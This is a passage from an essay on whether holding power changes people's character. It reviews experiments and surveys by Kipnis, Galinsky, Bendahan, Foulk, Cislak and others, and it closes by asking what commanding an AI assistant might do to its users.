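If the result is real, it counts against the idea that power only reveals character, because the researchers assigned both power and status at random. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), later work on the same combination led Nir Halevy, one of the researchers, and his colleagues to think that people in jobs with much power and little status are prone to behave badly because of the position, not because they are unpleasant. They advise companies to avoid creating such jobs. Character could still affect how people respond to these jobs. Fast and his colleagues expected agreeable people to treat others well even in these roles, and narcissistic people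 to be worse. They also suggested that showing respect to low-status powerholders, or giving them a chance of promotion, might remove the problem.

### Responsibility and accountability

Most of the theories described so far treat power as freedom. Tost argues that power can just as easily produce a sense of responsibility, because a person has power only if somebody else depends on them. When Leila, the pharmacist, thinks "I decide who works at Christmas", she may feel free. When a colleague asks for Christmas off to look after a sick child, Leila will almost certainly notice that the colleague depends on her. Tost expects real control over subordinates to make powerholders more considerate on the whole, because subordinates regularly make such requests.

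One experiment that Tost cites conflicts with Acton's belief that absolute power is the worst kind. In 2008 Handgraaf and colleagues studied bargaining games in which one person proposes how to divide some money. Proposers kept more for themselves as the recipient's power to retaliate by refusing the offer fell, but they became more generous when the recipient had no power at all. The researchers concluded that proposers felt responsible for recipients who were completely helpless. The prisoners at Stanford were also nearly helpless, but the guards still mistreated them, so the effect may depend on having no quarrel with the other person and no superior who wants you to be tough.

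Feeling powerful doesn't seem to be enough to create this sense of responsibility. Tost describes an experiment in which some participants wrote about an experience of power and others took a role with power over teammates. Only the role increased solidarity with the teammates. Tost and Johnson (2019), in *The prosocial side of power*, likewise found that control over subordinates made people feel responsible for them, but that feeling powerful did not.

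Tost suspects that the writing task partly explains why some experiments find that power makes people less considerate. The task asks people to recall controlling someone, which may remind them of a conflict. A father, for example, seldom thinks of himself as having power over his children until they misbehave. Participants also write about one person and then make decisions about another, to whom they owe nothing. Among the experiments Tost had cited, 11 of the 13 in which power made people less considerate used the writing task, while 9 of the 13 in which it made them more considerate used assigned roles. Tost did not search the literature systematically for this count, and several experiments came from the same few articles, so the 26 results are not all independent.

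Kipnis's 1972 experiment is one of the two exceptions on the unfavourable side. According to Tost, Kipnis told his supervisors that they and the workers would be in separate places because personality clashes had disrupted earlier sessions. That story could have made the supervisors expect trouble, but it can't by itself explain why those with institutional powers gave lower ratings than those without, unless expecting conflict mattered more to people who could fire someone.

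It may be possible to prompt a sense of responsibility. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which powerholders felt more responsible after thinking about another person than after thinking about themselves. But people who feel responsible may not act responsibly. A manager can feel responsible for her staff and still overrule them for what she believes is their own good.

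Accountability restrains people from outside, so it should work even on those who feel no responsibility. In a 2015 study by Oc, Bashshur and Moore, people with power divided resources and then heard from the recipients. When recipients said candidly whether the division was fair, the powerholders adjusted later divisions accordingly, although nothing obliged them to. This suggests that some selfish decisions persist because nobody objects. Objections may be rare in real organisations, since Tost notes that team members challenge a leader's views less readily than one another's.

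## Do brief laboratory manipulations tell us about years of command?

In 2003, Adam Galinsky, Deborah Gruenfeld and Joe Magee introduced the writing task that Tost distrusts. Participants recall a particular incident in which they had power over someone, meaning they could decide whether that person got something he or she wanted, or were in a position to evaluate that person. They describe what happened and how they felt. Other participants describe an incident in which someone had this kind of power over them. Galinsky et al. gave each person a sheet with 19 lines, which most people could fill in about ten minutes.

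In one of their experiments, the students then went to separate rooms to work through a packet of tasks while a fan blew in their faces and a camera recorded them. Of the 26 students who had written about having power, 18 moved the fan or switched it off, compared with 14 of the 33 who had written about lacking it. The groups' packets also differed. The high-power students divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the low-power students only predicted how someone else would divide them.

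A later experiment with 155 business students relied on the essays alone. Some students could take up to ten points at a time from a common pool, and others could give up to ten of their own points to one. Points they held at the end improved their chances in a draw for restaurant vouchers. Students who had recalled having power gave 5.38 points on average, compared with 3.84 for those who had recalled lacking it and 4.14 for a neutral group who had described the previous day. Those who had recalled having power also took more (7.20, against 6.33 and 6.70), but this difference was not significant on its own. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recalling power increases giving than that it increases taking.

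### A manager's morning

Suppose Ruth has managed a bus depot for ten years. By nine o'clock she has found cover for two drivers who phoned in sick, refused another driver's request for Friday off, signed the overtime sheet and told a mechanic that she is extending his probation. Her boss has emailed to ask why the number 14 was late again. She probably wouldn't describe any of this as an experience of power.

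A participant in a recall study picks one incident, probably a memorable one, and then deals with a fan or a stranger. Ruth makes dozens of small decisions about the same forty people, who will be back tomorrow and remember what she decided. Some can make her life difficult if she treats them badly. She also spends part of each day answering to somebody else, which is normal. Schaerer and colleagues cite a 2016 study that followed people for several days and found them in low-power positions more often than in high-power ones.

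Galinsky and his colleagues had a good reason for leaving all this out. In their first experiment, some participants were managers of a Lego-building task and controlled their subordinates' work and bonuses. Before the building was due to start, everyone played a hand of blackjack. Twelve of the 13 managers took another card, but only 11 of the 19 subordinates did. The managers may have acted boldly because they thought managers should, or because they were busy planning the Lego task and gave the cards little thought. The researchers designed the writing task to avoid both problems. But a large part of Ruth's job is acting as a manager should and having too much to think about.

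### Guesswork, low stakes and ambition

Sturm and Antonakis argue that the writing task invites demand effects. Someone who has just written about having power and must then divide money can guess what the study is about, while someone who has just described the previous day has no such clue. Researchers often have someone rate the essays to check the task, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the fan experiment, the essays scored 5.85 out of 7 for power in one group and 2.33 in the other, which shows only that participants followed the instructions.

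The fan experiment holds up fairly well against this criticism. When the researchers questioned the students afterwards, none suspected that the essay and the fan were connected. Even a student who guessed that the study was about power would probably not have known what they were expected to do with the fan. The criticism is more serious for studies like Guo and Yun's, in which students rated their own sensitivity to other people's emotions just after writing about power.

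Sturm and Antonakis also object that many experiments have little or nothing at stake. A participant who says she would keep the best office for herself doesn't actually get an office or take one from anyone else. This could bias the results in either direction, since people may be harsher on paper than to a colleague's face, but they may also be more generous when they have nothing to give up.

Studies of real managers involve real stakes but are subject to self-selection. Sturm and Antonakis point out that easily corrupted people may seek power for what they can get out of it. Random assignment solves this problem, but many of the students in these experiments may never want to run anything. If power mostly makes people who crave it feel more entitled, as the University of Melbourne reported, experiments on students will understate its effect on those who end up in charge.

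### High power or low power?

Schaerer and colleagues also found that most experiments cannot show whether having power or lacking it produced the result. They reviewed 399 studies, published in 153 articles up to February 2015, and recorded which groups each study compared.

| Groups compared | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High power and low power only | 257 | 64.4% |
| High power and a neutral group | 71 | 17.8% |
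| High power, low power and a neutral group | 68 | 17.0% |
| Low power and a neutral group | 3 | 0.8% |

In more than half of the studies that compared only high and low power, the researchers credited the difference to high power, although their data could not show this. They credited it to low power in only 6 per cent.

If participants in the high-power group seem bolder only because recalling powerlessness made the comparison group timid, promoting an ordinary employee will not make her bolder.

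The 2003 experiments suggest that high power made people bolder, rather than low power making them more cautious. When another 17 people played the blackjack hand without being managers or subordinates, 59 per cent took a card, almost the same as the 58 per cent of subordinates. However, the researchers tested this neutral group separately and had not assigned people to it at random. The common pool experiment did assign people to a neutral group at random, and they also behaved much like the low-power group. The sarcastic email experiment of 2006 suggests that low power can be responsible instead, because the unusual answers came from students who had recalled being powerless.

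### Does the writing task work at all?

Many Labs 3 repeated the email experiment on a large scale and found no effect, and later attempts to use the writing task have also had trouble. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies. The first used the writing task and the second exposed participants to words related to power. Neither significantly changed how powerful participants felt or how much they cared about their reputation. If a task doesn't make people feel powerful, it can't show what feeling powerful does. The researchers suspected that the writing task had problems when used online, so they modified it for the third study.

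Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, reports that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, widely dislike recalling and writing about power. This could distort results, because irritated participants may write carelessly, or their irritation may affect how they treat others.

FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* includes another failed replication, taken from a 2023 review by Boyce and colleagues of eleven years of student replication projects. The original study found that the effect of power depended on whether people felt ambivalent. Testing an interaction like this requires a large sample, so one student project is weak evidence against the finding.

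One finding supports the writing task. Lammers et al. reported that three of its effects, on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour, depended on how easily participants recalled the memory. Ruth could presumably think of dozens of examples, so if this is right, the task should work better on experienced managers than on students.

The history of a related technique is a reason to be cautious about this defence. In an experiment by John Bargh, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), psychologists published several failures to reproduce this result as discoveries about when the effect occurs. Together, the 15 tests done by 2012 were compatible with effect sizes from −0.1 to 1.0. Independent studies with plans registered in advance have since largely failed to find the effect. Remembering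 a real event is more vivid than reading a few words, so the writing task may have a more reliable effect. But Lammers and his colleagues' explanation needs the same kind of independent test before it can account for the failed replications.

The history also undermines Sturm and Antonakis's recommendation to replace the writing task with subtle cues like Bargh's, which participants are less likely to see through. They described the evidence for such cues as impressive.

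The failed replications are evidence against the writing task, but much weaker evidence about whether command changes people. Their participants didn't have to manage anyone, so the replications could all have failed even if running a depot for ten years changes a person a great deal.

### The hypocrisy paper

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky reported that powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless participants did, but cheated more themselves. When their power was illegitimate, however, powerful participants judged themselves more strictly than they judged others.

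In 2011 Stapel admitted to inventing data, and investigators at the Dutch universities where he had worked found fraud in dozens of his papers. Journals have not retracted the hypocrisy paper, so it would be wrong to call it fraudulent, but its findings could still be mistaken. It compared cheating by the powerful and the powerless, and Lammers and his colleagues themselves later reported that the effect of recalled power on unethical behaviour depends on how easily the memory comes. The hypocrisy paper's result still needs independent confirmation.

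### Leaders with real money

Sturm and Antonakis proposed giving participants control over other people's money instead of asking them to remember having power. Antonakis and three colleagues did this in two experiments at a Swiss business school, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015). They randomly made 162 students leaders and gave each of them one or three anonymous followers, who sat in the same room and had no say.

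By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, and points converted into cash. A leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' total by 60. Half the leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced the followers' total by 180. The researchers treated leaders with more followers or more options as more powerful, and counted either of the last two choices as corrupt because the leader gained less than the followers lost.

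In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how many made a corrupt choice. The first set of figures comes from a statistical model and the second from the leaders' actual choices.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
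| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the original experiment, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more selfish. In the replication, only having more options did. Leaders were also less selfish overall in the replication, possibly because they worked through three moral dilemmas between learning their role and dividing the money.

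Even in the original experiment, the effect of extra followers may have had little to do with power. The followers' total loss was the same however many there were, so when a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60 but three followers lost only 20 each. A leader may find it easier to take points when each person loses less.

The extra option in Giurge's experiment offered leaders a larger gain, 150 extra points (€7.50) instead of 50 (€2.50). Among leaders with three options, 25 per cent took the 50 points. Among those with four, 29 per cent took the 50 points and another 22 per cent took the 150. Nearly all of the increase in taking therefore came from people who chose the new option. These leaders may have been just as selfish as the others but unwilling to take so much from someone for €2.50.

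In practice this distinction may not matter much, because people with more power usually face greater temptations. If the depot starts letting Ruth award its repair contracts, its owners will care whether she takes bribes, and may not care whether the new power changed her or only led people to offer her larger bribes. But Kipnis claimed that power changes people, and these experiments don't show that it does.

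Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment is more like a promotion. Before anyone became a leader, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent said such a leader should choose the option that harmed followers, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then each made 15 decisions, in three blocks of five. All of them began with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen 72 received two more followers before the second block and the highly profitable fourth option before the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

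Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly all five times in a block rose from 20 per cent to 25 per cent after they gained followers, and to 39 per cent after they gained the fourth option. Among the others it was 14, 13 and 15 per cent. The first rise was not quite significant, but the second clearly was, so temptation again explains the result at least as well as a change in the leaders.

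Many leaders broke a rule they had supported. Among leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader should not harm followers, 81 per cent of those who gained power harmed followers at least once in the last two blocks, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty were less selfish at first, but there was no sign that honesty protected them once their power grew. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone, but it also affected those with less.

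### Managers at work

Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018), in *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, ran the experiment with people who already had power. Foulk writes in *Being the boss is not always good* that 108 managers and leaders from various industries took part for ten workdays. On half the days they did a task designed to make them feel powerful, and on the other days they did one that wasn't designed to do so. They then reported how they had treated their co-workers and how their co-workers had treated them.

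On days when they did the power task, managers reported behaving more abusively and felt that others were ruder to them. Foulk suggests that feeling powerful had raised their expectations, so they found colleagues rude for making no special effort to please them. The managers also found it harder to relax at home on those days. Agreeable managers, who value getting along with people, were less likely to become abusive.

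The study compared each manager with themselves on different days, so the results can't be due to unpleasant people winning promotion. The managers also dealt with real colleagues they would see again. But only the managers reported on their conduct, and feeling powerful may make a manager more willing to admit to shouting at somebody. Each manager also did both tasks, so they could more easily guess what the researchers were comparing. Reports from the co-workers, who did not know which task the manager had done that morning, would be much stronger evidence.

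The managers had the same jobs and subordinates on both kinds of day, so the study can show the effects of temporary changes in how powerful they felt, but not the effects of years in the job. It does suggest that experienced managers still react to feeling powerful.

### What ten years might add

Habit could strengthen the effects of power. The first time Ruth interrupts a driver explaining why he was late, she may feel bad about it. If he says nothing and she gets her way, she will find it easier the next time. Subordinates seldom challenge their leaders, so she may go for years without hearing that she has become rude. Kipnis would add that each time a driver obeys, she has another reason to credit her order rather than the driver for the work.

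Getting used to power could also weaken its effects. Once the novelty of being in charge wears off, Ruth may feel no more powerful on an ordinary day than the drivers do. She also sees how her decisions affect people, whereas a student who leads strangers for an hour never finds out what happened to them. After seeing a good driver leave because she kept refusing him Fridays, Ruth may treat the next one better.

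A brief experiment cannot show whether the effects of power grow or fade over years of command. Suppose an experiment shows that an hour of power makes people 0.2 standard deviations more callous. If practice strengthens the effect by 5 per cent a year, it will be 0.33 after ten years. If people get used to power and the effect halves every two years, it will be less than 0.01 by then.

To find out which is right, researchers would have to measure people before they gained power and for years afterwards, and compare them with others who wanted the same position and narrowly missed it. Suppose colleagues rate rudeness on a seven-point scale, and the average rises from 2.0 to 2.5 for people who win a promotion and from 2.0 to 2.3 for the runners-up. Time and the strain of competing would account for 0.3 of the winners' rise, and the promotion for the remaining 0.2. However, disappointment may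 make the runners-up ruder, which would hide some of the effect of power. The first measurement would also have to come well before the contest, since candidates tend to be on their best behaviour while competing.

Studies that measure established powerholders only once can't show whether power changed them. This limits Kipnis's household studies, which were early evidence on lasting relationships. Giurge and colleagues raise the same problem with research on rank and moral reasoning, since the way people reason may affect who gets promoted. They cite one suggestive result from 1990, in which managers reasoned in a less principled way about business dilemmas than about other dilemmas. That looks more like a habit tied to the job than a general change in character, although the business dilemmas may have been different in kind.

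Studies of people who held power for more than a moment offer little evidence that repetition alone makes them worse. In Bendahan's study, the 96 leaders whose power stayed the same made 15 decisions in one session, with complete control over a follower's pay and nobody to correct them, and became no more selfish. The leaders who became more selfish had gained new opportunities. But Ruth makes far more than 15 decisions in a week, and Bendahan's leaders never met their followers or heard from them, so they had little chance to develop either contempt or a sense of responsibility. Foulk's managers still reacted to a short task at work, which is some evidence that people do not become entirely used to power.

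## Is control enough, or must someone suffer?

When Ruth, the depot manager, tells a driver to work on Sunday, her order combines four things. She controls outcomes that matter to him, since she can discipline him if he refuses. He complies. She believes he has a mind and could have chosen otherwise. And she sees his face fall, or hears him argue. If years of giving such orders led Ruth to think less of her drivers, any one of the four, or several together, could be the cause.

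In other situations, control, compliance and visible distress don't all occur together. A charity trustee who cuts a distant clinic's grant controls what happens to its patients, but she gives them no orders and sees none of them suffer. The organiser of a village fête gets volunteers to comply although she has no hold over them. The father of a screaming toddler has control over the child and can see its distress, but the child doesn't comply. A child moving toy soldiers gets his way every time, but he knows the figures have no minds.

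The theories disagree about what must happen for power to change the person who holds it. In Kipnis's account, the powerholder must have control, gain compliance, and conclude that the target did not act freely. That conclusion only makes sense about something that could have acted freely, so the powerholder must also believe that the target has a mind. The target does not have to suffer. In Keltner's theory, control is enough, because it brings rewards and removes constraints. Suffering would matter if powerholders rationalise what they have done, as in one of the explanations Kruglanski tested, because a supervisor who has hurt nobody has nothing to excuse.

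### What each study contained

The table sorts the main studies by these components. It leaves out compliance, which few of the researchers varied.

| Study | Real target? | Did participants believe in one? | Did anyone suffer? | Did participants have control? | Whom the outcome concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strickland, 1958 | No | Apparently | No | Yes | Own workers |
| Stanford prison, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the guards | The prisoners |
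| Kipnis, 1972 | No | Apparently | No | Yes, half of them | Own workers |
| Kipnis's couples, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, to varying degrees | Own partner |
| Paper aeroplanes, 1981 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Could only give orders | Own workers |
| Festa, 1991 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Could only give orders | Own subordinates |
| Overbeck and Park, 2001 | No | It was a role play | No | Yes, in one role | People they emailed |
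| Galinsky et al., 2003 (common pool) | Only in memory | Yes | Unknown | Only in memory | Third parties |
| Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Conversation partner |
| MacLellan, 2013 | No | Three of seven doubted it | No | Yes, four of seven | Own workers |
| Bendahan and colleagues, 2015 | Yes, but anonymous | Yes | Some lost money, unseen | Yes | Own followers |
| Foulk's managers, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes, in their usual jobs | Co-workers in general |

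A person with power can devalue a subordinate even when nobody suffers. In Kipnis's experiment, the workers did no real work for the supervisors, and nothing the supervisors did could hurt them. Yet supervisors with institutional powers rated the workers lower than supervisors without them did. Strickland's supervisors likewise came to distrust a worker who did not exist.

The workers in Kipnis's experiment were fictitious, so devaluation does not require real suffering. The thought of suffering may still have contributed, since a student who docks an imaginary worker's pay can picture the man's resentment, as Kruglanski's participants did. The experiment also doesn't show how often control leads to devaluation. It was small, and Festa found no devaluation among leaders who could only give orders.

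No experiment in the table shows that power changes people even when they don't believe they are commanding someone with a mind. Kipnis's supervisors thought they were directing people, and his explanation depends on that belief. MacLellan's pilot is the only one in which several participants are known to have doubted that the workers existed. The doubters were two of the three development students and one of the four business students, far too few to compare their ratings with the other participants'.

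In a better test, experimenters would tell half the supervisors at the start that the workers were invented, and ask everyone to judge the same production figures. If having institutional powers lowered the ratings equally in both groups, believing the workers were real would not matter. If it lowered them only among supervisors who believed this, Kipnis's explanation would gain a good deal of support. The questions would need care, since a participant can judge whether invented output is good but may find it silly to say whether an invented man deserves promotion.

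Compliance alone does not explain the 1972 result. Both groups of supervisors saw people doing what the company wanted, but only those with control over pay and jobs gave the lower ratings. However, nobody has shown that control has the same effect when workers ignore orders. McFillen's experiment included failing workers, but all its supervisors had power.

The compassion study involved real distress but no control, the reverse of Kipnis's experiment. Even together, the two studies don't show that people who command others care less when those others suffer, because neither included both command and suffering.

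Of the studies in the table, only the Stanford prison experiment clearly contained all four components, but its staff coached the guards to be tough. The experiment also suggests that resistance matters separately from suffering, since by Zimbardo's account the guards became much harsher after the prisoners rebelled.

Visible suffering might even restrain a powerholder. In a study by Oc, Bashshur and Moore, powerholders adjusted their decisions after candid feedback from recipients. Kipnis's workers never complained, so his supervisors had no such reason to reconsider. If complaints do restrain powerholders, one whose targets never show distress could become worse than one who sees it every day.

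Researchers could vary all four components in one experiment. With about 800 supervisors, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from any one component. They would need about 3,200 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size, such as control lowering ratings more when someone suffers. No study of power described so far comes close to that design.

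### Power over others and control of one's own life

Control over outcomes is hard to isolate because a promotion usually brings freedom as well as authority. When Ruth became manager, she gained forty people to command and the right to arrange her own day. In 2018, Aleksandra Cislak and three colleagues used surveys to try to separate the two. They expected power over others to go with worse conduct and personal control to go with better.

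The first survey covered 793 Polish adults, about four in five women, with an average age of 25. Participants answered one question about their power over others and three about their control over their own lives. They also rated their own verbal aggression, for instance whether they couldn't help arguing with people who disagreed with them.

The second survey covered 445 working Americans and measured exploitativeness with statements such as "It doesn't bother me to benefit at someone else's expense". The third covered 557 Polish employees, from assistants to top managers, and measured both outcomes. In these two surveys, the power questions were about influence in the participant's own organisation.

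The table gives the correlations before any adjustment.

| Survey and outcome | Power over others with outcome | Personal control with outcome | Power over others with personal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, verbal aggression | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Second, exploitativeness | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.29 |
| Third, verbal aggression | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| Third, exploitativeness | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.47 |

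People who reported more power over others described themselves as slightly more aggressive or exploitative, although the association in the second survey (0.09) was not significant. Personal control was mostly unrelated to either outcome, with only one significant association, in the third survey (−0.10).

Cislak and her colleagues then looked at both kinds of control together. In the first survey, each extra point of power over others still went with 0.21 more points of verbal aggression, but each extra point of personal control now went with 0.17 fewer.

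An invented example shows how a link can appear only after adjustment. Suppose 100 people each have high or low power over others and high or low personal control. The two tend to go together, so 35 people are high on both, 35 are low on both, and 15 have each mixed combination. The table shows each group's average aggression score out of 7.

| | Low personal control | High personal control |
|---|---|---|
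| Low power over others | 4.0 (35 people) | 3.6 (15 people) |
| High power over others | 5.0 (15 people) | 4.6 (35 people) |

In each row, people with high personal control are 0.4 points less aggressive than people with low control. But if we ignore power and average everyone in each column, both averages are 4.3. The difference disappears, an effect statisticians call suppression, because most people with high personal control also have power over others, which is associated with more aggression.

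The real correlations work in the same way. If personal control had no link of its own with aggression, its overlap with power should still have given it a correlation of about 0.44 × 0.18, or 0.08. The actual figure was 0.01. Adjusting for power turns that shortfall into a negative link:

(0.01 − 0.18 × 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44²) = −0.09

This link is small, measured in standard deviations. On the same basis, the link between power and aggression rises from 0.18 to 0.22. Together the two measures account for about 4 per cent of the variation in verbal aggression.

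The adjusted results were in the same direction in the other surveys. In the second, power over others predicted more exploitativeness, but the negative link with personal control narrowly missed significance. In the third, both links were significant when the researchers combined aggression and exploitativeness into one measure.

In the third survey, top managers rated their power over others at 5.33 out of 6, twice the 2.65 that ordinary employees gave, and reported more personal control (5.02 against 4.11). But they were not significantly more exploitative (3.17 against 3.01) or verbally aggressive (4.10 against 3.80).

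Cislak and her colleagues attribute this to two opposing influences. They estimate that the top managers' greater power over others went with an extra 0.42 points on the combined measure, while their greater personal control took away 0.27. They argue that earlier studies may have underestimated how much power corrupts because those studies left out the influence of personal control.

A company that promotes someone gives them both kinds of control at once, so the overall difference is the relevant one. That difference was 0.24 points and narrowly missed significance. The separate estimates matter more for jobs that give one kind of control without the other. A shift supervisor, for example, may give orders to twenty people while her own boss dictates how she spends her day. If Cislak and her colleagues are right, she is at more risk of becoming aggressive than a director with far more power.

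### Why the surveys can't show cause

Every participant described their own power and conduct in the same sitting. Quarrelsome people may win arguments and conclude that they have power over others. People whose lives are going badly may feel they control little and also snap at everyone. Someone willing to admit to bossing people about may be equally willing to admit to exploiting them, while a more guarded person denies both. Adjusting for personal control does not rule out any of these possibilities. Cislak and her colleagues acknowledged that aggression or exploitativeness might come first, and called their evidence about what drives the links preliminary.

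A particular concern is that people's answers about power may reflect their personality as much as their position. Kim and May (2025, *A two-factor scale of perceived power*) developed separate questionnaires for power over others and for what they call personal power, the ability to resist other people's influence and run one's own affairs. In a sample of 220 people, power over others correlated at 0.65 with dominance, measured by how well words such as "forceful" described the participant. Personality is less of a problem for Cislak's third survey, where reported power rose steeply with actual rank.

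Cislak and her colleagues thought it would be difficult to evoke only one of the two processes by putting people in high positions in an experiment. Kim and May partly overcame this difficulty by having 247 participants each recall and write about two situations, one in which they had high or low power over others and one in which they had high or low personal power. Each task changed the feeling it targeted and had no significant effect on the other.

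So researchers can apparently induce the two feelings separately, at least for a few minutes. But they measured only how participants answered questions about power. Someone who has just described controlling another person will naturally agree more with the statement "I dictate what others do". The next step would be to repeat the procedure and record how participants then treat somebody.

Cislak and her colleagues also read Kipnis as blaming the corrupting effects of power on powerholders' belief that they control events. Their results for personal control seem to contradict that explanation, but they asked people about control over their own lives, while Kipnis's theory concerns the belief that one's orders caused somebody else's behaviour. A manager can be sure that her staff work only because she makes them, and still feel that she has little control over her own life.

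### Feeling powerful

In 2012, Cameron Anderson, Oliver John and Dacher Keltner studied the sense of power directly, using nine samples with 1,141 people in total, to learn whether it is a stable trait or depends on the relationship. They found some of each. People who believed they could get their way in a group also believed they could influence its members' opinions, so their sense of power was consistent within one setting. It was only moderately consistent across relationships.

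Ruth may therefore feel powerful with her drivers, less so with her own boss, and hardly at all with her teenage son. *It’s All About Power*, an article on the German version of Anderson's questionnaire, adds that people can feel powerful without a formal position. An employee may make the decisions in a negotiation, and feel powerful, without official authority to make them.

People with a high sense of power were no more inclined to exploit others, and they scored lower on Machiavellianism. They were also more generous and more likely to believe in a duty to care for the weak. These are again self-reports, and people who rate their own influence highly may rate their generosity highly too. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that feeling powerful is enough to corrupt someone.

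Cislak's distinction is one way to reconcile them. Anderson and his colleagues found that people with a high sense of power also tended to feel in charge of their own lives. Kim and May found that scores on Anderson's questionnaire correlated about equally with their measures of power over others (0.26) and personal power (0.27). If power over others goes with worse conduct and personal power with better, a questionnaire that measures both could show no overall link with bad conduct. Anderson's findings on generosity would need a further explanation, because opposite effects that cancel out would produce no link rather than a favourable one.

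The compassion study by Van Kleef and colleagues also measured sense of power, so its high scorers may have controlled others, felt free of others, or both. High-power listeners were less keen to befriend their partners, which could reflect independence as easily as a habit of command.

### Worse towards one person or towards everyone?

Most of the studies in the table measured how powerholders treated or judged the people under them. When Lord Acton wrote about corruption, he meant a broader change in character. A manager who gives her assistant too little credit has wronged one person, but she may still be decent to neighbours, waiters and strangers. If being in charge has made her ruder to all of them, she has become a worse person.

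Kipnis's explanation covers only the first kind of change. If Ruth credits her own orders for a driver's punctuality, she may think less of that driver, but she has no reason to think less of her dentist. Keltner's theory predicts a wider change, because a disinhibited person is disinhibited with everyone. Habit could also produce carry-over, in which the way someone dealt with an earlier target changes how they treat third parties. After ten years of interrupting drivers who don't object, Ruth may interrupt her sister without noticing.

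Strickland's supervisors distrusted one of their two workers more than the other, which is a little evidence that power can change how someone sees one person in particular. Supervising could still have made them somewhat more suspicious in general, because the experiment had no comparison group of students who judged the workers without supervising them.

There is little evidence on third parties, and most of it is indirect. Recall studies usually measure how participants treat a third party after remembering a time they had power, not after commanding someone, and the results conflict. Recalling power made students more generous in the common pool experiment, but Tost counted more experiments with the opposite result.

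Foulk's managers reported being more abusive to real co-workers on days when a task that didn't involve those colleagues had made them feel powerful. This comes closer to showing that power changes how people treat those outside their command, but some of the co-workers may have been the managers' own subordinates, and the abuse may have been limited to them. The managers' behaviour towards family or strangers would be better evidence.

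Kim and May asked 246 people to imagine booking a birthday table with a sea view, then hearing from the restaurant's owner on the night that all such tables were taken. People who reported more power over others said they would be more dissatisfied, while personal power made no difference. The owner was not their subordinate, so the result concerns a reaction to a third party. But the link was weak, with a standardised slope of 0.15 that only just reached significance, the scenario was imaginary, and annoyance at losing a table is at most a minor moral failing.

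In *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, Lai (2023) recruited 377 people through Facebook and LinkedIn, asked about their power, and then randomly assigned them to describe either poor people or rich people as a group. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of power over others was associated with rating the poor about 0.25 points less competent and the rich about 0.43 points more competent. People with more power over others did not rate the poor as less warm.

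Nobody in the study controlled the people they were judging, so if power caused these opinions, it affected how people see strangers. Lai calls the study an experiment but assigned only which group each participant judged, not how much power the participant had. People who believe that the rich are capable and the poor are not may be more likely to seek authority. Lai also measured power over others with items from Anderson's questionnaire, which, according to Kim and May's results, measures personal power about equally well.

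Lai's findings also conflict with earlier work. In 2009 Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported that power over others reduced stereotyping and that personal power increased it. Lai notes that a larger replication found considerably smaller effects, and that neither kind of power differed significantly from a control condition. Researchers can't yet say reliably how either kind of power affects people's views of those they don't command.

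Researchers repeating Kipnis's 1972 experiment could also ask each supervisor to rate a worker from another team whose output was the same as that of their own workers. Suppose supervisors without institutional powers rate both their own workers and the outsider 5.5 out of 7. If supervisors with those powers rate their own workers 5.0 and the outsider 5.5, power has changed only how they judge the people they command. If they rate both 5.0, it has changed how they judge workers in general. To test whether power also affects how supervisors treat other people, the researchers could have a receptionist who knows nothing about the experiment record how politely each supervisor behaves on the way out.

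## What does this predict for people who command AI every day?

Suppose the bus company gives Ruth an AI assistant. By nine o'clock she has told it to redraw the rota around two sick drivers, shorten a letter to the council and work out why the number 14 was late. It never argues or asks for time off. Within a month she is giving it more orders each day than she gives her forty drivers.

Many people now work by giving orders to AI. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 249,834 conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude on its website in April and May 2026. In 72 per cent, the user led the work and the chatbot assisted. The user's tone was bluntly commanding in 81.5 per cent of conversations, polite in 5.6 per cent and rude in 0.9 per cent. Rudeness may be undercounted, because Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had first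 removed the conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5 per cent), and some of those may have been abusive. The sample also leaves out Anthropic's agents, such as its coding tool.

Most psychologists define power as control over things that matter to someone else, so Ruth may have no power over the assistant, because perhaps nothing matters to it. But the supervisors in Kipnis's 1972 experiment thought less of workers who did not exist, because they believed the workers were real. The effect on Ruth could therefore depend more on what she believes about the assistant than on what it actually is.

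### What each mechanism predicts

If Kipnis was right about attribution, Ruth will credit the new rota to her own instructions and think little of the assistant. She uses it all day, and its makers have trained it to do as she says, so she constantly has reason to think "I caused that".

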